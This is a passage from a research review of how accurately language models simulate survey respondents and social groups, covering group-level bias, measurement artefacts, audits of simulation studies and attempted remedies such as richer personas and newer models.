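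The models were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. That pattern doesn't hold on every question: in the study of individual answers about vaccines, errors fell as education rose in all three models, but income made no detectable difference once the other characteristics were held constant.

The comparison with the average is harsh in one respect, because the survey's average is unknown until the survey is run. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) separates errors about the whole population from errors about groups. It expresses a prediction's accuracy as the number of real group members a pollster would have to interview to do equally well. On a question that splits a group evenly, a random sample of 15 people is typically off by about 13 percentage points, one of 27 by about 10 and one of 163 by about 4.

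Across twenty groups, giving every group the survey's overall result was worth 15 respondents. The eleven OpenAI and Anthropic models in the test, among them some of the newest, ranged from 6 to 27 when their prompts contained no survey results. Prompts that included the question's real overall result made them far more accurate:

| Prediction for a group | Without the overall result | With the overall result in the prompt |
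|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17 | 130 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 27 | 163 |

All eleven models then beat the overall result used alone. A model's errors for a group also correlated strongly with its errors for the whole population (0.68 to 0.89). Simply adding Claude Fable 5.2's predicted difference between the group and everyone else to the real overall result raised its value from 27 respondents to 116. So the models' predictions contained a good deal of information about how groups differ, and much of their error came from mispredicting the public as a whole.

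This is nearly the reverse of what Shor and colleagues found, where overall results were decent but estimates for parties had large errors. The newer models probably explain some of the difference, and so does the task, since these models estimated results for whole groups, while Shor and colleagues had theirs play one respondent at a time. Grief-Albert and colleagues had already found that instruction-tuned models do better when asked for a group's percentages. The kind of group also matters. Men and women answer most questions alike, so for broad groups like these the overall result alone was as informative as 179 respondents, while the best model without that result was only as informative as 34.

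Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic result when they compared models with human annotators, the people who label texts for researchers, on tasks where the right label is a matter of opinion. Under conditions that they describe as common in practice, models predicted a group's average judgement better than human annotators did, even annotators who belonged to the group. This is compatible with Ratto's result because the models were compared with individual annotators, and one member's opinion can be far from the group's average. If members rate a comment 3 on average and typically differ from that by a point, a model that guesses 3.5 will usually be closer to the average than a randomly chosen member. A model that is as accurate as a sample of six respondents can therefore predict the average better than one member does and still be far too inaccurate for a poll.

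### Rare combinations of traits

Companies often promote simulation for groups that pollsters can't easily reach. Shor and colleagues conclude that models are substantially worse at simulating less common groups, such as Black Republicans. Their paper is an unfinished draft, and its detailed figures are for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Group | Respondents | Average error | Issues with the correct majority |
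|---|---|---|---|
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 points | 27 of 30 |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 points | 27 of 30 |
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 points | 25 of 30 |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 points | 15 of 30 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo's average error was no larger for Black Republicans than for white Republicans, but the model was much worse at predicting which side most Black Republicans took, doing no better than a coin toss. One possible reason is that Black Republicans were more evenly split, so an error of the same size more often changed the predicted majority. The survey may also have been wrong about some of those majorities, because a random sample of 121 people typically misses by four or five points on a closely divided question. The model predicted Black Republicans' opinions badly, but it was nearly as bad at predicting those of Republicans in general, and these figures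 don't show that the group's rarity caused the problem.

Even so, models are likely to have trouble simulating people with unusual combinations of traits. Shor and colleagues ran the same regressions on real and simulated answers to see which traits the models relied on. The models relied heavily on party, and there was much less evidence that they used other traits accurately. If a model answers for a Black Republican as it would for any other Republican, it will be wrong wherever the two differ. A test that compares groups only by party can miss these errors.

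The order of the details in a persona also affected the results. Shor and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo simulate the same 200 respondents 100 times, changing only the order of their demographic and ideological details. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. On each of the 30 questions, the highest and lowest results differed by 6 to 20 percentage points.

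However, these are the extremes of 100 runs. The standard deviation was between 1.3 and 4.0 points, so a typical order changed the topline by a few points. Some of that variation may have been randomness in the model's answers, which repeated runs in one fixed order would measure. GPT-3.5 Turbo is also several generations old. But a researcher normally uses only one order and can't tell from a single run whether its result is extreme.

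### Why studies disagree about the direction

*Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* lists 19 studies of differences between groups and reports that accuracy varies with the demographic trait, the country and the cultural topic. The same model can therefore produce both compression and exaggeration, so some of the disagreement about them is real.

How closely simulated answers match real ones depends heavily on the topic. Ratto found that models erased differences between groups in access to services and other parts of everyday experience, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race or ethnicity on some other questions. A plausible reason is that people write much more about what Democrats or women supposedly believe than about how long people on low incomes wait to see a dentist. Models can also misjudge the everyday experience of a whole population.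 In the test by Bafna and colleagues, simulated Baltimore residents went for walks a few times a week, while real residents did so a few times a month.

*DOCKET* (2026) tests whether models can raise the concerns that different groups express when American federal agencies invite public comments on proposed rules. Assigning a group to the model hardly changed what it wrote. Real commenters concentrated on a few provisions, while the models spread their claims almost evenly. One possible explanation given in the paper is that training text contains many realistic examples of groups answering surveys but few of them commenting on regulations, so models may have less material on which to base a persona.

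The size of the real difference between two groups also limits how far a simulation can exaggerate or understate it. If 90% of one group and 10% of the other hold a view, a simulation can widen the gap by at most 20 points but can shrink it by up to 80. If the figures are 52% and 48%, it can widen the gap by up to 96 points but can shrink it by only 4. Studies of famous partisan disputes and studies of everyday questions can therefore find errors in opposite directions even when they use the same model.

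Models also differ from one another. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models roughly doubled the differences between groups, while base models shrank them. In Ratto's tests, models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. A finding about one model may therefore not hold for another, or even for the next version from the same company.

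The remaining disagreement comes from the measures. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculated how much of the variation in answers a trait explains. In their American data, politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulations. With around 100 simulated answers per question, chance inflates such figures by only a few percentage points.

The share of variance explained by group can rise even when the groups move closer together. Suppose two real groups average 3.5 and 2.5 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.2 within each group. A simulation gives averages of 3.3 and 2.7, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The gap has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.6, which is compression. But the share of variance explained by group has risen from 15% to 50%, which looks like exaggeration. Both descriptions are correct, but the second mostly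 results from flattening, because the simulated members of each group differ so little from one another. Chen, Zhu and Zheng avoid this ambiguity by also measuring the gaps, which were two to four times too large.

Bafna and colleagues' simulation of Baltimore residents flattened differences of opinion, since the simulated residents agreed with one another more than real residents did. But in three of the four comparisons between groups, it correctly predicted which questions would separate the groups and in which direction.

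Researchers can also exaggerate differences between groups when they turn a model's output into answers. For example, a model might correctly estimate that 60% of one group and 40% of another support a policy. If the researcher records only the most likely answer for each persona, simulated support becomes 100% and 0%. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) finds that when models state a group's percentages in words, the most popular answer sometimes differs from the one implied by the probabilities they assign to each option.

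### Who loses when the data are wrong

Understating the differences between groups harms different people than exaggerating them does. If 40% of people on low incomes and 10% of everyone else had trouble getting a doctor's appointment, but a simulation reported 15% for both, a health department relying on it would see no reason to open a clinic in a poor district. Ratto warns about such uses in policy design and in health and employment advice. The groups with the largest errors in those tests also have the least money and influence to correct a mistaken policy.

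Exaggeration is more likely to mislead a campaign. If 40% of Republicans support a proposal but the simulated figure is 10%, the candidate may stop talking to Republicans about it, and hundreds of thousands of voters will never learn that they agree with the candidate. Campaigns can already buy simulated focus groups of the kind Karpas describes, with hundreds or thousands of synthetic voters who differ in age, ethnicity, region, sexuality and religion. Each extra trait lets a strategist ask about a smaller group, for which there is less real data to check the answer against.

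Chen, Zhu and Zheng estimated how often such errors would change a decision. They used the simulated answers to choose which group a team should target. This led to the wrong group in half of the American cases and in most of the cross-cultural ones. In up to 41% of the cross-cultural cases, the simulated answers showed a split between groups that the real answers didn't. The decisions were hypothetical, and a wrong choice matters little when the real groups hardly differ. But an invented split could lead a team to spend money on separate messages for people who would have responded to the same one.

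In rulemaking, simulated comments could cause some groups to lose their say. American agencies must consider the comments they receive and answer the significant ones. According to *DOCKET*, no single group raises all the concerns that matter, and the models agreed most with government and industry. If an official used simulated comments to represent people who hadn't written in, those comments would mostly repeat the views of organisations that already take part.

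These errors also affect Republicans and other conservatives, who aren't usually counted among disadvantaged groups. In several of the tests, the errors were largest for them. Someone who relied on simulated Republicans would often believe that real ones were more uniform and more extreme than they are.

### A comparison that would settle the direction

To find out whether a model exaggerates or compresses, researchers could ask it and a large sample of real people the same questions and fit one line through the results:

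$$s_{gq} - s_q = k\,(r_{gq} - r_q) + \varepsilon_{gq}$$

Here r is the real level of support in group g on question q, s is the simulated level, and the terms without g are the toplines. A k above 1 means that the model exaggerates the differences between groups and the whole public, a k between 0 and 1 means that it compresses them, and a negative k means that it usually gets their direction wrong. If the leftover errors ε are large, the model is making the wrong groups differ, whatever the value of k. Subtracting the real topline from r and the simulated topline from s keeps an error about the whole public from being counted as an error about a group. The researchers would report variation inside groups separately.

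Researchers should draw the questions at random from a large collection and estimate k for each topic, so that averaging doesn't hide differences between topics such as abortion and dentists. Each model should answer every question twice, once by playing individuals and once by giving percentages for the group. If k changed with the method, the exaggeration would come at least partly from role-play.

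Small human samples could make an accurate model appear to compress the differences between groups, because random errors in the measured differences push the estimate of k toward zero. A survey of 100 people per group is typically off by about five points on a group's level of support, and many real differences are no larger than that. Researchers can measure this effect by splitting the human sample in half and treating one half as the simulation. If that half and the model both produce a k of 0.8, the model isn't compressing the differences.

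The questions should be new, and the researchers should register the model's answers before the survey begins, to rule out memorisation. Some survey participants should estimate the groups' answers as well as give their own. Shor and colleagues point out that people also have a distorted picture of partisans, so a campaign strategist who would otherwise rely on personal impressions needs to know whether the model's picture of Republicans is more distorted than the strategist's own.

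## How much of a result comes from the way it was measured?

A weak test can make an accurate simulation look biased or a bad one look accurate. The order of the details in a persona can change the answers, individual errors can cancel out in an average, and most of the models in Chen's sharing game looked far more partisan when they could be generous without giving anything up. Researchers have found several other ways a method can produce a result, and some are easy to prevent.

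### The letter in front of the answer

To measure a model's opinions, researchers often give it a multiple-choice question without a persona and read off the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and so on. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models this way on 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. All the models had a substantial bias related to the letter A, strongest in the small ones.

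The standard remedy is to ask each question with the options in every possible order and average the results. Suppose a model picks option A 80% of the time, whatever A stands for. It will seem 80% in favour of a policy when A is "yes" and 20% in favour when A is "no", which averages to 50%. If the model really favoured "yes", the average would still be above 50%.

The base models had almost no preferences left. Their averaged answers were split almost equally among the options on every question, even on whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most real people answer no. Instruction-tuned models' answers were further from an equal split, but not consistently closer to real people's answers. GPT-4 came closest to the census, yet on 19 of the 25 questions its answers were still closer to an equal split than to the census.

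A model that splits 50 to 50 on a question can appear to share the opinions of a particular group. It is 5 points away from a group that splits 55 to 45 and 30 points away from one that splits 80 to 20, so it seems to represent the first group. But it is just as close to a group that leans the other way, 45 to 55.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in the opinion surveys that Santurkar and colleagues had used. Santurkar's base models had seemed closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics, the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. They had seemed to represent widowed people and those over 65 badly, and those groups' answers were the least even. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that the apparent shift toward liberal, well-educated Americans after instruction tuning is also partly an artefact. That weakens one piece of evidence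 about where a model's default position comes from. It doesn't affect the debates in which default agents rated problems from 0 to 10, because those ratings involved no lettered options.

The newest models in the study date from 2024, and the larger models' answers did move closer to the census after instruction tuning. The main prompts also contained no personas, so the results are better evidence about models' default positions than about silicon samples. Still, shuffling the answer options is easy, and researchers should do it. They should also compare every model with a guess that gives each option an equal share, as the SimBench score does.

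### Ratings that agents give themselves

Many simulations, including Taubenfeld's debates, ask agents to rate their own attitudes. A person's attitude usually exists before the question is asked, but an agent's rating is text that the model generates from the prompt, and small changes to the request can change it. In pilot runs for *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) saw several models default to the midpoint of a five-point scale. They therefore told the models to use the whole scale and not to adjust their answers to be socially desirable. Researchers who study drift without such an instruction could mistake this tendency for a change of opinion toward the middle.

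Asking directly can also reveal the purpose of an experiment. *The PIMMUR Principles* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) describes a simulation of friendships in which agents had to say whether their new opinion of another agent would be "negative or positive". The paper recommends asking the agent to write about the others without forcing a choice.

Agents can also change their stated attitudes without changing how they treat their group. When Chen told agents about another group member's success or disgrace, they changed what they said, and some spent points to display the group's badge or publicly disavow the member, but they treated the rest of the group as before. A researcher who had collected only ratings would have reported a change in group loyalty that the sharing game did not show.

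Studies that make claims about behaviour should give agents something to do, rather than only asking them questions. For opinions, answers may be all that researchers can observe, but they can at least ask each question in a positive and a negative form, as Brockers and colleagues did.

### Models as judges of text

Letting agents write freely creates another problem, because researchers then have to score the text and often use another model to do it. Zhou and colleagues show that the verdict can depend heavily on which model is the judge. They had six models read the instructions from published simulations and judge whether those instructions steered the agents toward the expected result. Gemini 3.7 Flash found no steering in 73% of the simulations it judged, while GPT-5.6 Terra found no steering in 28%.

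Human experts also judged 33 of the simulations. Zhou and colleagues measured each model's agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa ranged from 0.24 for Gemini to 0.61 for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8. The models often flagged prompts that gave agents personality traits, which the experts considered a legitimate way to make agents differ.

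A judge that makes different errors about each group is a more serious problem than one that makes random errors, which mostly make differences between groups harder to detect. If a judge mistakes blunt writing for hostility, and a model makes its Republican agents write more bluntly than its Democratic ones, the study will report that the Republican agents are more hostile even if they aren't. Adding judges won't help if they all make the same mistake. Researchers need people to score a random sample of the text from each group, and they should report how well the judge agrees with those people for each group separately.

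### Whether a scale measures the same thing

Psychologists usually measure an attitude with several questions. For example, people who are absorbed in their jobs tend to agree both that the working day passes quickly and that they think about work with pleasure. The two answers are correlated because the same attitude influences both, so we can use their average to learn something about the person.

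If a scale of work engagement measures the same thing in a model as in people, simulated workers who score 5 should answer the individual questions much as real workers who score 5 do. Their scores should also predict the same other things, such as how well they say they perform. A model might instead give similar answers to different questions because the questions are worded alike. It could then produce the right average and consistent answers even though those answers don't measure engagement.

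Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested this with a 2020 survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about change at work, engagement and performance. The researchers gave 37 models personas based on 100 of these employees, with details such as age, education and role. They combined five comparisons into a score from 0 to 1: how answers were distributed, how they correlated, how consistent they were, whether one attitude seemed to affect performance through another, and how groups differed.

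| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Best language model | 0.81 |
| Statistical method fitted to 163 other employees | 0.82 |
| Real answers of the same 100 people | 0.89 |

The statistical method, a Gaussian copula, reproduces how often people choose each answer and how their answers to different questions are correlated, without processing any language. The comparison somewhat favors this method, because it used 163 people's answers to the same questions, and researchers who use simulation often have no such answers.

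Other results are harder to attribute to the way they were measured. A simple classifier could tell simulated questionnaires from real ones almost perfectly. On the engagement scale, ten of the 37 models reproduced the human grouping of questions no better than chance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also trained a statistical model on simulated answers and tested its predictions on real people. It did worse than predicting the average for everybody (an R² of −0.14), while a model trained on real answers explained 28% of the variation. The simulations would also have misled a researcher studying what makes people perform well, because on four of seven paths they showed a significant indirect effect of an attitude on another outcome where the human data showed none.

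The models reproduced some group differences well. Changing a persona's role between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46. Models could rarely recite the questions, and those that could didn't score higher, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the successes.

The audit can't settle whether the scales measure the same thing, because the formal check gave unreliable results on such a small sample and the researchers left it out of the score. But the audit does show why matching averages aren't enough. Anyone who plans to analyse a simulated scale should first check how its questions relate to one another in real data, and whether conclusions drawn from the simulated answers hold for real people.

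### Repeatable and wrong

Simulated survey samples can give consistent results without closely matching people's answers, although researchers normally trust a measurement more when it gives the same result twice. *Consistently Wrong*, a post on a research centre's blog (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), summarises a survey about plant-based meat that Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr ran three times at weekly intervals, with real participants and with samples generated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. When the models generated a whole batch of respondents from one prompt, the samples passed 59% of the checks for consistency between weeks. When the models first created a varied set of personas and then expanded it, the figure was 86%, almost the same as for the human samples (87%). Agreement with people's answers was still below 0.50, on a scale where 1 is best, in nearly all the synthetic samples.

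A larger sample doesn't help either. If each simulated answer has a systematic error b and a random spread σ, the expected squared error of the average of n answers is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Simulating more agents reduces random error but not bias. Suppose 50% of real people support a policy and the model's true rate is 60%. With 100 agents, random error adds about 5 points either way to the 10-point bias. With 10,000 agents it adds only about half a point, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 61%, which looks precise but excludes the real figure of 50%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* and found that population estimates stopped improving after about 50 to 100 simulated individuals.

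They also found that richer personas could make predictions about individuals more accurate while making the overall distribution of answers less accurate. A study that reports only one of these measures can therefore present a change as an improvement even though it made the other measure worse. Repeating a simulation is still worthwhile, because an unstable result can't be trusted. But measuring accuracy requires a comparison with people, and a margin of error that counts agents as respondents is meaningless.

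### Hundreds of defensible set-ups

Anyone who creates a silicon sample has to choose a model, a temperature, the details in each persona and whether to ask the questions together or separately. Few of these choices have an obviously right answer. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, combined nine models with different settings, amounts of personal detail and ways of presenting the questions into 252 set-ups. Each simulated the same 85 people answering two psychological scales, one measuring belief that people get what they deserve and the other comparing gut feelings toward African Americans and European Americans.

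The real correlation between the two scales was 0.26. The simulated correlations ranged from −0.40, which would suggest that the scales were opposed, to 0.78, which would suggest a close link. The most accurate set-up, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24, but the same set-up gave 0.00 at a temperature of 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5. A researcher who tried a few settings and reported the most convincing result could, without inventing any data, have supported almost any conclusion about how the scales are related.

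Part of this spread comes from the small sample of 85 people. When Cummins repeatedly split the real participants in half, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24, and a simulation's typical error was only slightly larger, at 0.26. In 89% of the splits, one set-up came closer to one half's correlation than the other half did. But that set-up contained no information about the participants, so it can't have succeeded by simulating them, and with so many set-ups, some will match by luck.

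Cummins then repeated Argyle and colleagues' test of whether simulated survey answers are related to one another as real ones are, using 500 of the respondents and 66 set-ups. Thirteen set-ups produced no usable results, partly because models refused to guess people's gender, age or race. In the other 53, the correlation between the simulated and real patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84. Argyle and colleagues' own sample scored 0.72, which was better than most but not an outlier. An analyst who had chosen one of the worst set-ups might have concluded that silicon samples don't work.

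Cummins recommends running all the plausible set-ups and reporting the full range of results, or choosing a set-up on half the human data and testing it on the other half. Splitting the data this way requires a large sample. With the 85 participants, the set-up that did best on the first half missed the correlation by 0.003 there and by about 0.38 on the second half. With the 500 respondents, the chosen set-up scored 0.88 on the first half and 0.80 on the second. A set-up that works well for one question may also fail on another. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with full personal details did best in the second study but ranked in the bottom third in the first.

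### Experiments the model has read about

Models' training data also includes a great deal of social science. In 2025 Flint Ashery and colleagues reported that groups of agents developed shared conventions without central control. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a list, gaining 100 points if the names matched and losing 50 if they didn't. After many rounds with changing partners, the whole population settled on one name.

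Barrie and Törnberg raised two objections in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025). The first is that, after a match, the program removed every other name from the agents' lists, which made further matches more likely whatever the model did. The second is that the agents might have recognised the experiment. To test this, they described the game to 14 models and asked whether it reminded them of any theory, what to do after a match and how it would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice, and many also predicted that the players would agree. Barrie and Törnberg used GPT-4.1 to sort these replies and checked all of its labels by hand.

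In their *Reply*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out that the description mentions only two players. Every model they asked assumed it had a single opponent. If agents had stuck to the first name that worked, as the models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different names and the population would never have agreed. Agents also couldn't predict which name would win just from knowing that players tend to agree. Yet the populations favoured some names over others even when individual agents showed no preference, and the favourites differed between models. Small groups that never changed their choice could also overturn an established convention, although the textbook advice is to keep following it.

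The reply is convincing about those two results but less convincing about agreement itself. Populations of simple programmed agents also reach agreement in this game, so we learn little about whether language models resemble people when they do the same. Both sides are partly right on the general point, because a model that can name an experiment may not use that knowledge, but sometimes does. Bose found that mentioning Asch in the prompt made a model conform. Prior knowledge can also affect how people behave. Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach the textbook outcome in coordination games.

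Barrie and Törnberg say that disguising the names or symbols is unlikely to help, because a model can still recognise the structure. An entirely new game would work, but someone would have to run it with people to get a human baseline. Surveys are easier, because researchers can register their predictions before anyone has answered the questions, as Bafna and colleagues did in Baltimore. They also fixed the model, the prompt and the threshold for success in advance, so they couldn't search afterwards for a set-up that gave better results. Their main model passed four of its six tests, and they reported the two it failed.

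### Missing controls

Zhou and colleagues audited 576 studies from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026, using six principles whose initials spell PIMMUR. Most of the studies simulated groups of interacting agents.

| Principle | What it requires | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different backgrounds or characters | 85% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to one another, not to figures supplied by the researcher | 93% |
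| Memory | Agents keep a record of earlier rounds | 84% |
| Minimal control | The prompt doesn't push agents toward the expected result | 47% |
| Unawareness | The model can't work out what the experiment is about | 38% |
| Realism | Researchers compare the results with data from real people | 36% |

The percentages leave out studies that didn't provide enough information. Overall, 91% of the studies broke at least one principle, close to the 90% found in a pilot review of 39 papers. Only 14 studies clearly met all six principles.

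The headline figure overstates the problem. Breaking one principle doesn't make a study's conclusion false, and two of the six principles, minimal control and unawareness, depend on the model judges that disagreed so much. A study failed on either one if as few as three of the six judges counted against it. Recognition of the experiment counted as a violation whether or not it affected the agents, which is the point Flint Ashery and colleagues dispute. But the figure for realism doesn't have these problems, and it is the lowest of all. Nearly two thirds of the studies had no comparison with real people.

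To find out whether the faults mattered, Zhou and colleagues repeated five published simulations with and without them. In one, agents spread fake news, and the original prompt told them to "demonstrate" confirmation bias, a tendency to believe what fits one's existing views. Without that sentence, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56% to 33%. In a message-passing game, the message changed faster once the researchers removed the original prompt's request for accuracy. Agents also followed the majority less when they had to learn its opinion from a conversation instead of reading a count of votes. In the fifth simulation, the original result held. A few agents still ended up with far more friends than the rest, even when agents chose friends after talking to them and couldn't see how popular they were.

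The remaining simulation concerned friendships among three agents. Balance theory predicts that people avoid being friends with two people who are enemies. Balanced patterns fell from 61% to 34% when agents had to infer the relationships from conversation. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the original agents had been acting out a theory they recognised. But the study lacks a simpler control, a comparison with chance. If each of the three relationships were friendly or hostile at random, five of the eight possible patterns, or 62.5%, would count as balanced. By that standard, the original agents showed no tendency toward balance, and the new ones tended away from it. Zhou and colleagues observed that the new agents preferred to keep both friends, which would make balanced patterns less common.

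Comparisons with chance or with a simple rule, such as the lookup table that Chen, Zhu and Zheng used, are often the cheapest controls.

Another control is to change a detail of the setup that shouldn't affect the result. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had two agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In any single round, a player earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Both personas described a strategic player who wanted to earn as much as possible. When the description was a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often. The gap was about as large for Claude Haiku 4.5, but it was 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point for DeepSeek V3.2.

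Repeated interaction can magnify a small difference, because an agent that defects early gives its partner a reason to defect in every later round. A researcher who tested only GPT-5.2 with bulleted personas might have concluded that language models are selfish, while one who tested only DeepSeek might have concluded that persona format doesn't matter.

Ye and colleagues distinguish changes that ought to affect a result from those that shouldn't. When they connected agents in a simulated social network slightly more often to others who shared their opinion, the share of interactions between like-minded agents rose from 46% to 54%. Real networks probably work this way too, so this sensitivity isn't a fault in the simulation, but researchers making claims about echo chambers should specify which kind of network they mean. Changing how the program recorded past moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma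 made little difference, so simulations aren't sensitive to every change, and researchers have to test which ones matter.

Ye and colleagues accept that every method is sensitive to something, but say that other fields have developed standard checks for their own weaknesses. They also accept that nobody can test everything, and argue that the amount of checking should depend on the claim. A simulation used only to suggest an idea for a later study needs a few checks. One used to explain why people become polarised needs more, and one used to recommend a policy needs the most.

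### A checklist for reading or running a simulation

1. Shuffle the answer options, and compare the model with a guess that gives every option an equal share.
2. Ask for opinions in both positive and negative wordings. If the claim is about behaviour, give the agents a choice with consequences.
3. If a model scores the text, have people score a random sample from each group and report how often they agree.
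4. Before analysing a scale, check that its questions go together as they do in real people and that the scores predict the same things.
5. Judge accuracy against people. Neither repeating the simulation nor adding agents removes a systematic error.
6. List the defensible set-ups in advance and report the results of all of them, or choose one on part of the human data and test it on the rest.
7. Ask the model what the experiment is about. If it knows, use new material or register the predictions before the human data exist.
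8. Remove any instruction that describes the expected result, and compare what remains with chance and with a simple statistical prediction.
9. Repeat the simulation with reworded personas and with models from several companies.

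## Can the bias be removed or corrected?

Better measurement can show which biases are real, but it doesn't remove them. Researchers have tried four main remedies: using a newer model, telling the model more about each person, training it on survey data, and correcting its answers afterwards using some human answers. These remedies don't include telling the model to ignore group identity, because an accurate simulation has to reproduce people's real prejudices.

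### Newer models

If simulations fail because the models are weak, their errors should shrink as models improve, and on some tasks they do. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable public models, estimated groups' opinions much more accurately than GPT-6 Luna did. Wang and colleagues tested eleven models and found that larger ones generally made better use of extra details about a person. Models that reason at length before answering had no consistent advantage.

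The evidence is less encouraging when models play one person at a time. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the demographic details, party and ideology of real survey respondents. The table shows the results for a survey on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. Each figure is the model's value divided by the human value, so 1 would be a perfect match.

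| | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of opinion within each party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, the only leading commercial model of the three, matched people least closely on every measure. This may be partly because it answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, which makes it easy to keep the answers consistent. The other two models answered each question separately.

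Other tests don't have that problem. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, rebuilt their digital twins on GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but got the best overall results from the older GPT-4.1. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, used ten models in place of the human participants in 12 published studies. Neither larger models nor simple combinations of models reliably came closer to the human results.

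Greater general ability may not reduce the bias, because simulating a group takes different skills. A more capable model is better at estimating what a typical Republican thinks, but if it gives that answer for every Republican, the simulated party becomes too uniform. It can also draw on far more information than most people have, which is a handicap when it simulates someone who doesn't follow the news. A newer model is a sensible choice for estimating what percentage of a group holds a view or for processing a long profile, but researchers can't assume that it lacks an older one's faults.

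### More information about each person

Peng and colleagues ran the most extensive test of whether personal detail helps. Their participants had earlier spent about two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions, including personality tests, reasoning problems and questions about economic preferences. The researchers created a twin of each person by putting all of that person's answers into GPT-4.1's prompt. They then asked 1,784 of these people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes and ranged in subject from hiring algorithms to luxury goods.

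The researchers calculated accuracy as one minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, divided by the scale's range. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. They also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins that also gave higher answers.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
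|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers made the twins only slightly more accurate than 14 demographic details did, and the difference could be chance, but they improved the correlation more. Suppose two people answer 2 and 4. A model given only their demographic details might answer 3 for both, while the full twins answer 3 and 5. Both methods are off by one point each time, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

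A correlation of 0.20 is still weak. If a company used the twins to pick out the half of its customers most interested in a product, it would put about 56% of customers in the correct half, compared with 50% by tossing a coin. This assumes that interest and the twins' scores both follow a bell curve. The twins' averages were also imprecise, missing the human averages by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking about ten people.

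Peng and colleagues describe five distortions behind these results:

1. *Insufficient individuation.* The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers GPT-4.1 gave with no information about the person (an average gap of 0.175 of the scale) than to the person's own (0.252).
2. *Stereotyping.* The twins were closer still to personas with only demographic details (0.132).
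3. *Representation bias.* They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.
4. *Ideological bias.* They trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and were more accepting of hiring algorithms.
5. *Hyper-rationality.* They tended to know the correct answer when people didn't, and to choose more strategically.

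The comparisons behind the first two findings are somewhat harsh. Personas played by the same model share its errors, and a person's answer contains some randomness that no twin could predict, so even a good twin might be closer to another persona than to the person it simulates. But the lack of variety doesn't depend on those comparisons.

Park and colleagues had more success when they ran similar checks on their interview-based agents. When given only demographic details, Claude Opus 5.5 agents agreed with a generic persona on 75% of answers and with the real person on 61%. When interviews and survey answers were added, agreement with the generic persona fell to 64% and agreement with the real person rose to 73%. The richer prompts also removed roughly half of seven statistical distortions, including low variety and excessive correlation between opinions, but did not reduce hyper-rationality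 in economic games.

The two studies probably got different results because Park's personal data related more closely to the new questions. Park's agents mostly predicted social attitudes from life stories and other social attitudes, while Peng's twins often had to predict reactions to unfamiliar situations from personality tests and puzzles. In three of Wang and colleagues' datasets, the most informative fifth of the personal details contained about half of the predictive information. A shorter profile can therefore work nearly as well if it contains the right details. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell by only 2.3 percentage points, about a quarter of what the interviews had added.

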